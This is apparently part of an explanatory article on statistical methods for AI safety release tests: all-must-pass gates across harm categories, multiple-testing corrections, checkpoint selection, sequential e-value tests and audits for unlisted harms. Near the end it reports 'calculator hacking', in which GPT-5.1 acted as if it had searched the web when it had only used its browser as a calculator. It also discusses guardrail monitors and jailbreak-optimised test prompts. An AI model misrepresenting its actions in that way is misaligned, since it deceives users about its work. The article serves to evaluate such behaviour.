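Technology companies face the same problem when they run A/B tests, which show a new version of a product to one random group of users and the old version to another. Teams at Spotify choose success metrics that a change should improve and guardrail metrics that it must not harm by more than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the company's rule that a team releases a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly within its margin. The rule also blocks a change if any metric is significantly worse or if a check finds a fault in the experiment.

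A change must pass every guardrail, so Schultzberg and colleagues test each one at the full level α. They divide α among the success metrics, because a change needs to improve only one of them. The guardrails instead need a correction to their power. If each of G independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all of them pass with probability 0.8^G, which is 33% for five guardrails and 11% for ten.

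Their remedy is to divide β, the accepted chance of refusing a good change, as Bonferroni divides α. If the experiment is large enough that each of the G guardrails fails a harmless change with probability at most β/G, the chance that at least one does is at most β, however the metrics are related. When the rule also requires a significant result from the success metrics, the divisor becomes G + 1.

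Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this rule 100,000 times for each setting, with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks. They wanted to release at least 80% of good changes. When the metrics were independent, an uncorrected design released only 26% of the changes that improved every success metric and harmed nothing. Dividing α among the tests, the usual correction, increased this to 32%, mainly because the checks for harm then produced fewer false alarms. The design that also corrected power released 86%. It released changes with no effect at most 4.5% of the time, within the 5% limit.

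For a model to have an 80% chance of passing all 12 harm categories, the same method requires a 98.3% chance of passing each one (1 − 0.2/12). The evaluator has to choose the model failure rate at which to require this. That rate must be below the tolerance, because a safe model right at the tolerance will usually fail the test however many prompts the evaluator uses.

Drug companies make the same adjustment. The FDA suggests that a trial with two co-primary endpoints have about 90% power on each, to keep the chance of success on both at 80% or more. For a treatment effect of half a standard deviation, *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials* gives a sample size of 83 patients per group, compared with 64 for a single endpoint. A trial that can succeed on either of two endpoints needs 78, because it has to correct α for two tests instead. A larger trial may be impossible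 for a rare disease, as *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* points out. A developer can usually write more hate prompts, but recruiting more weapons experts may be as hard as finding more patients with a rare disease.

### When results are correlated across categories

These calculations mostly assume that the category results are independent. Positive correlation makes a safe model more likely to pass, because its unlucky results tend to fall in the same tests instead of causing many different ones to fail. Zhang and colleagues repeated their safe-upgrade simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples, making some or all of the examples share their random variation across slices.

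| Share of examples with common variation | All-must-pass | All-must-pass with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0% |
| Half | 63% | 8.5% |
| All | 96% | 65% |

The 96% in the last row matches the pass rate for a single slice. When the slices share all their variation and have the same true improvement, they pass or fail together, so the 32 tests amount to one. Bonferroni still corrects for 32 tests, which lowers the upgrade's chance of passing by almost a third.

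Outcomes in drug trials are often correlated because the same event can count towards several of them, and this raises the chance of succeeding on all of them. *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics* (2026) describes a trial in which every endpoint includes cardiovascular deaths, and estimates the correlations to calculate that chance. A safe model's chance of passing every red-team category rises in this way only if the categories share prompts or jailbreak templates.

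An evaluator who does share prompts can plan for fewer tests than there are categories. Schultzberg and colleagues use a formula from the geneticist Dale Nyholt for the effective number of independent tests,

M_E = 1 + (M − 1)(1 − V/M),

where M is the number of tests and V is the variance of the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. With no correlation, every eigenvalue is 1, V is 0 and M_E equals M. With perfect correlation, V equals M and M_E is 1. In the simulations with correlations of 0.99, dividing by the effective number brought the chance of releasing a good change down from 95% to 87%, closer to the intended 80%, which means that the experiment could be smaller. Schultzberg and colleagues found little benefit with five success metrics and five guardrails unless the correlation was strong.

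### From one model to a pool of models

A developer may also want to know what share of the models that pass are good. The 5% level doesn't limit this share. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) studies this problem for a developer who screens many candidate models with a set of automated tests.

Let σ be the chance that a good candidate passes the whole set and q the chance that a flawed one does. If the pool holds n₊ good candidates and n₋ flawed ones, the expected share of good models among those that pass is

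n₊σ / (n₊σ + n₋q).

Pollanen calls this the precision of the release gate. His main example has 1,000 flawed candidates and 10 good ones. Suppose the gate passed every good model and 2.9% of the flawed ones, the highest false-pass rate in the running example. It would release 10 good models and 29 flawed ones, for a precision of 26%. For a precision of 99%, q can be at most about one ten-thousandth of σ.

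In Pollanen's example, each test wrongly passes a flawed candidate 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time. If the tests err independently and a candidate must pass all eight, a flawed candidate passes with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, and a good one with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. Just over 99% of the candidates that pass are good.

Tests rarely err independently, since a flaw that one test misses is likely to escape similar tests. Pollanen represents this with a latent-factor model, in which an unobserved quantity θ influences a candidate's results on every test. A candidate's score on a test is

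√ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

where θ and ε are independent standard normal variables. The value of θ is the same for all of a candidate's tests, while ε is new noise for each test. The candidate passes the test if its score is above a cut-off, which Pollanen sets separately for good and flawed candidates to give the 5% and 30% error rates. Among flawed candidates, a high θ means that the flaw is good at escaping detection. The correlation between any two scores is ρ. Once θ is fixed, the tests are independent, so he can calculate the chance of passing from the binomial distribution and then average over θ.

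The table shows how many tests a candidate must pass, with no failures allowed, for a precision of 99%.

| Correlation ρ | Tests | Good candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Fewer than one good model in ten passes at a correlation of 0.5. Pollanen proves that an all-must-pass gate can reach any precision below 100% if there are enough tests with the same error rates and correlation. But the share of good models that pass falls towards zero as the number of tests grows.

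Using separate prompts for each category would remove the correlation in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, which comes from chance in the sampling of examples. Pollanen's correlation would remain, because it comes from differences among the candidates. A developer also can't estimate it from a public leaderboard, because leaderboards include both good and flawed models, and differences in their overall quality can make tests look more correlated than they are among the flawed models alone.

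Underestimating this correlation can lead a team to release more flawed models than it expects. Pollanen gives another example, in which a team has 500 candidates, 10 of them good, and each must pass all 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, precision is 94% and the team can expect to release 0.4 flawed models. If the correlation is actually 0.4, precision is 62% and the expected number is 4.3.

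A team could avoid relying on the model by running the gate on candidates already known to be good or flawed. Pollanen calculates that the team would need about 221,000 flawed candidates to prove 99% precision for a gate chosen from a shortlist of 20, even if none of them passes. The calculation assumes 100 flawed candidates for every good one, and a gate already known to pass at least 30% of the good ones. No language-model developer has that many independent models to test.

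### Allowing some failures

Pollanen finds that when tests are independent, requiring a candidate to pass at least 15 of 20 works much better than requiring all 20. With the same error rates, the 15-test rule passes almost every good candidate, and 99.6% of the candidates it passes are good. Requiring all 20 raises this precision slightly but passes only 36% of the good candidates. Correlation between the tests removes most of the room to require fewer passes. At a correlation of 0.3, precision is only 86% even when candidates must pass all 20.

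This rule suits noisy tests of a single criterion. An evaluator might test whether a model helps with weapons by using direct questions, role-play and translated prompts, and treat each result as imperfect evidence of one underlying weakness. Pollanen warns that such a rule is "not a licence to waive requirements that are each mandatory", which belong in separate all-must-pass checks. The 12 harm categories are mandatory requirements. If a model had to pass only 11 of them, one that always helped with weapons but passed the other 11 would always be released.

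For the same reason, his figures for the number of tests don't carry over to the number of harm categories. In his model, every test can expose the same flaw, so more tests catch more flawed candidates. But a privacy test can't detect a flaw that affects only the weapons category. Suppose flawed candidates have a 1% failure rate in one category and 0.1% in the rest, while good ones have 0.1% everywhere. With 1,000 separate prompts per category and 100 flawed candidates for every good one, about 26% of the candidates that pass are good, whether there are 12 categories or 100. Good and flawed candidates fail the added categories equally often, so adding them leaves that percentage unchanged but lowers the share of good candidates that pass from 96% to 69%.

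The developer can improve precision by testing each category with more prompts. With 2,000 prompts per category and at most 5 unsafe responses allowed in each, a candidate with a 1% failure rate in one category passes that category's test about 0.007% of the time. With 12 categories, precision rises to 99.3%, and 82% of good candidates still pass.

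## When a correction is still needed: separate claims, many checkpoints and repeated tests

The all-must-pass test needs no correction because the evaluator fixes one claim in advance, that the model is safe in all 12 categories. A correction becomes necessary when the evaluator chooses the claim based on the results. This happens when a developer publishes a list of the categories a model passed, releases whichever of several models passed, or keeps repairing and retesting a model until it passes.

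### One verdict or a scorecard

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of exactly 1% in six categories and never fails in the other six. It passes the all-must-pass test only if all six bad categories falsely pass at once, which happens less than once in a billion evaluations. Now suppose the developer also publishes a scorecard that marks each category as passed or not. Each bad category has a 2.9% chance of a false pass, so the scorecard contains at least one false pass 16% of the time. The 5% guarantee covers the release verdict but not the scorecard as a whole. A Bonferroni correction, which allows at most 2 unsafe responses per category, would cut the chance of any false pass on the scorecard from 16% to 1.6%.

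The developer can avoid the correction by publishing the scorecard only when all 12 categories pass. It then contains an error only if an unsafe model has passed, and the verdict already limits that to 5%. When the model fails as a whole, the developer can still list the categories that Holm's procedure clears. If each category has its own prompts, the chance of any false pass under this combined rule is still at most 5%. (The rule never clears more than Hochberg's procedure, a relative of Holm's that starts from the largest p-value and keeps its level for independent tests.)

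Confidence limits need a similar correction. If a model gives 2 unsafe responses to 1,000 hate prompts, the 95% upper limit for its failure rate is 0.63%. Among 12 such limits, the chance that at least one is too low can again be as high as 46%. For 95% confidence that all 12 hold, each needs a confidence level of about 99.6%, which raises the limit for hate prompts to 0.95%.

Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that separate claims need no correction. In his example, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and draws one conclusion about each. Each conclusion rests on a single test, so each has a 5% error rate, and Rubin holds that this would be true even with millions of tests. The 14% chance of at least one error in three tests matters only if the researcher wants to conclude that there is a difference in at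 least one subject.

This is right for some readers of a scorecard. A school that decided in advance to look only at self-harm faces a 2.9% chance of a false pass, however many other categories are on the scorecard. It is wrong for a developer who approves the model for every use whose category passed, because that developer selects categories by their results and relies on every pass being correct. Rubin considers claims about a single hypothesis and claims that at least one hypothesis is true, but the claim that every pass is correct is neither. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* proposes a rule that covers this claim. Researchers should correct if and only if they put more emphasis on some results because of their small p-values, so under this rule the developer needs to correct and the school does not.

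### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and may test several before choosing one to release. Unlike an extra category, an extra checkpoint makes it easier to release an unsafe model, because only one checkpoint has to pass.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through up to 100 candidates, testing each on 2,048 examples. Each candidate scored 0.0205 below the existing model on average, just beyond the tolerance of 0.02, so any release was an error. With 100 candidates and no correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials, which implies that a single candidate passed about 3.6% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of candidates cut the 97.5% to 3.0%. The 97.5% assumes that the candidates' sampling errors are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to give similar responses to the same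 prompts, so a real search would usually inflate the error rate less.

The correction depends on the number of checkpoints, not the number of categories. With four checkpoints in the running example, the evaluator tests each at 1.25% and allows at most 3 unsafe responses per category. A checkpoint with a 0.1% failure rate in every category then passes 80% of the time, compared with 96% if it were the only checkpoint. With 20 checkpoints, the evaluator tests each at 0.25% and allows at most 1 unsafe response per category, so the same checkpoint passes only 2.5% of the time.

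A developer with many checkpoints should therefore choose one using separate development prompts and then test it at the full 5% level. This method also kept false releases within the target in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. The developer can compare any number of checkpoints this way, as long as the final test prompts aren't used to choose among them.

### Learn then Test

Sometimes the developer wants to certify several candidates and choose among them afterwards. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), gives a general method for this. They designed it to adjust the settings of a trained model, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. Applied to checkpoints and harm categories, the method has five steps.

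1. The developer fixes a list of candidates. The null hypothesis for each is that it is unsafe in at least one category.
2. The evaluator tests every candidate in every category and calculates exact p-values.
3. For each candidate, the evaluator keeps only the largest of the 12 p-values. By the same argument as for the all-must-pass test, this is a valid p-value for the candidate's null.
4. The evaluator applies a method that controls the family-wise error rate across candidates, such as Bonferroni.
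5. The developer releases any candidate that the method clears.

In the last step, the developer can pick the most capable cleared candidate, even if it measured capability on the same data. With probability at least 95%, every cleared candidate is safe, so the guarantee applies to whichever one the developer picks.

Testing in a fixed order can replace the Bonferroni correction. The developer ranks the candidates before the test, usually putting the one that looks safest first. The evaluator tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The evaluator can clear an unsafe candidate only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The table shows four checkpoints in the developer's order.

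| Checkpoint | Unsafe responses in its worst category | Largest p-value | Bonferroni, 1.25% each | Fixed order, 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05% | Cleared | Cleared |
| B | 3 | 1.0% | Cleared | Cleared |
| C | 4 | 2.9% | Not cleared | Cleared |
| D | 6 | 12.9% | Not cleared | Not cleared |

Testing in a fixed order clears one more checkpoint here, but it would have cleared none if the developer had put D first. Angelopoulos and colleagues report large gains in power over Bonferroni in their experiments, where nearby settings behave alike and a sensible order is easy to find. If the best starting point is unclear, the evaluator can start from several places in the order and divide the 5% among them.

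*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses the same approach to certify configurations of a single language model. A second model, called a guardrail, checks each statement as the language model writes it. If the guardrail rates a statement as too risky, the system generates it again. The evaluator tests a list of configurations, which differ in the threshold for regenerating a statement and in other settings. The null hypothesis for each configuration is that its average risk is above a chosen limit. The evaluator gives each configuration a share of the permitted error and certifies those with p-values at or below their share.

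Kang and colleagues set the limit at 10% and tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 with prompts optimised to break the models' refusals. Every configuration they evaluated stayed below that limit, and stricter thresholds gave lower and steadier risk. Their proof multiplies probabilities as if the tests were independent, which is doubtful when all configurations answer the same prompts. The union bound gives the same guarantee without assuming independence.

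The certificate is weaker than it sounds, because the measure of risk is the guardrail's own estimate of whether a response is unsafe. A response that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe passes the filter and also counts as safe in the test. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guardrail. They also certify one overall risk, so a configuration could pass with a high failure rate in the weapons category if it did well in the others. Taking the largest p-value across categories would fix that.

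### Testing again after a repair

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1.5% on weapons and gives 14 unsafe responses to the 1,000 prompts. The developer trains it to refuse those 14 prompts and reruns the same test. The model now gives no unsafe responses and passes, although its failure rate on the rest of the pool may still be 1.5%. A stricter significance level would not help, because the count would still be zero. The p-value is valid only if the prompts are a random sample that had no influence on the model.

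Errors also arise when a developer learns only whether each change passed and uses that to decide what to try next. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated such a developer, who proposed 50 changes to a medical-style prediction model and tested each on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. With each test at the 10% significance level, the developer had at least one harmful change approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that accuracy had risen by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

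Feng and colleagues show that a correction works if the developer learns only whether each model passed or failed. The developer's next model can then depend only on the sequence of earlier verdicts. Ten attempts allow 1,023 such sequences, each leading to one possible model, and the evaluator can apply Bonferroni to all of them. A developer who stops at the first pass needs much less correction, because a later attempt happens only if every earlier one failed. That leaves ten possible models, so each can be tested at a level of 0.5%, which allows 2 unsafe responses per category.

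When developers keep testing changes after one is approved, Feng and colleagues pass the significance level used on the approved change to later tests. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 attempts, plain Bonferroni correction led to two approved improvements on average, while their methods led to between 4.5 and 5.5. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a different method, which uses techniques from data privacy to let an analyst check many hypotheses against one held-out dataset. Feng and colleagues object that methods of this type need far more test data than many fields can collect.

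A developer who needs to see the failures in order to repair them should use fresh prompts for the next test. Each p-value is then valid, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of tests. If ten successive repairs all leave one category at 1% unsafe responses, there is a 25% chance that at least one version passes. The evaluator must therefore also divide the 5% among the attempts before the first test. For example, the first attempt could get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later attempt half as much as the one before, so that the total never exceeds 5% however many attempts there are. With 1,000 prompts per category, the limit is then 3 unsafe responses in each of the first two attempts and 2 in each of the next two.

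Zhang and colleagues also point out that small increases in the failure rate can add up when developers compare each release with the one before. If each release may be worse by up to 0.5 percentage points, the failure rate can rise by 2.5 points over five releases without breaking the rule. Comparing each new model with the same fixed standard, such as a 1% tolerance, prevents this.

### Adding prompts until the result is clear

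An evaluator may want more data on an unchanged model. Suppose a category whose true failure rate is at the 1% tolerance narrowly misses the limit of 4 failures, so the evaluator adds 1,000 prompts and applies the limit of 12 for all 2,000. The second chance to pass raises the category's false-pass rate from 2.9% to 5.6%, above the permitted 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

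Sequential tests avoid this by using e-values instead of p-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. The gambler can stop at any time, because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values from successive rounds can also be multiplied and remain valid.

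In the running example, the gambler can start with a stake of 1 and bet that a category's failure rate is 0.2% instead of 1%. Each safe response multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each unsafe response multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

and at higher failure rates it is below 1. A result called Ville's inequality then puts the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 at no more than 1/20, or 5%. The evaluator can therefore clear the category as soon as the stake reaches 20.

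This takes 373 prompts if every response is safe, compared with 299 for a test with a fixed number of prompts, and each unsafe response adds about 200 prompts. After 1,000 prompts, the evaluator can clear a category with at most 3 unsafe responses, compared with 4 in the fixed test. In return, the evaluator can keep adding prompts to a category with a borderline result. The model passes once all 12 categories have reached 20.

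A repaired model counts as a new model, so it is tested on new prompts with its own share of the 5% error rate, and its stake starts again at 1. If that share is 2.5%, the stake has to reach 1/0.025, or 40.

### Harms that nobody listed

A model can pass all 12 categories and still be dangerous in a way that no category covers. People often look for such harms by hand, following up whatever looks suspicious. Zhou and colleagues show how to draw valid conclusions from this kind of search. Their null hypothesis is that the model performs well enough on every group of prompts that makes up at least a certain share of the pool. The auditor doesn't have to list the groups in advance and can change groups at any time. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a random prompt from it and places a bet before seeing the response.

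For example, an auditor might suspect that the model fails on 10% of prompts in some group, when the limit is 1%. Each unsafe response then multiplies the stake by 10, and each safe one multiplies it by about 0.91. Two unsafe responses among 18 prompts bring the stake above 20, which is enough to conclude that the model has an unsafe group. The prompts must be drawn at random, because a single prompt written to break the model shows nothing about a group large enough to matter under this null.

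A search that finds no failing group supports a much weaker conclusion. Zhou and colleagues test a separate null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget. Rejecting it shows that this strategy won't find one within that budget. It shows that the model is safe on every large group only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming general robustness after a weak audit.

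OpenAI researchers have tried to quantify what an audit could have missed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have a new model answer past ChatGPT conversations, then compare the results with its behaviour after release. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that no new type of misaligned behaviour by GPT-5.4 would appear in about 0.003% or more of real ChatGPT traffic. They tested this on about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

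They assumed that the audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new types. They then divided the 5% by 10, which gives 0.5% per type. A type with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The audit found no new type, which supports the hypothesis under these assumptions.

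The researchers did not need to divide by 10 for this conclusion. If one or more new types are above the threshold, the conclusion is wrong only if the researchers miss all of them. The chance of that is no higher than the chance of missing any particular one, so the all-must-pass argument applies. At the full 5%, the threshold would be about 0.0022%, and they would not need to assume a maximum number of types. They would need the correction to claim that a list of new types was complete, because missing any one of them would then be an error.

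The assumption about the audit matters far more. If the audit had a 30% chance of missing a new behaviour that appeared 20 times, the error rate would be about 30%, whatever the threshold. The only evidence that it would catch such a behaviour is one retrospective case. An audit of simulated conversations would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, before the model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because the behaviour was fairly common.

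Using the same test before release would also require accurate simulated conversations. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of calculator hacking was 0.0017% of responses, below the test's threshold, but the rate after release was 0.035%. Even an accurate simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.
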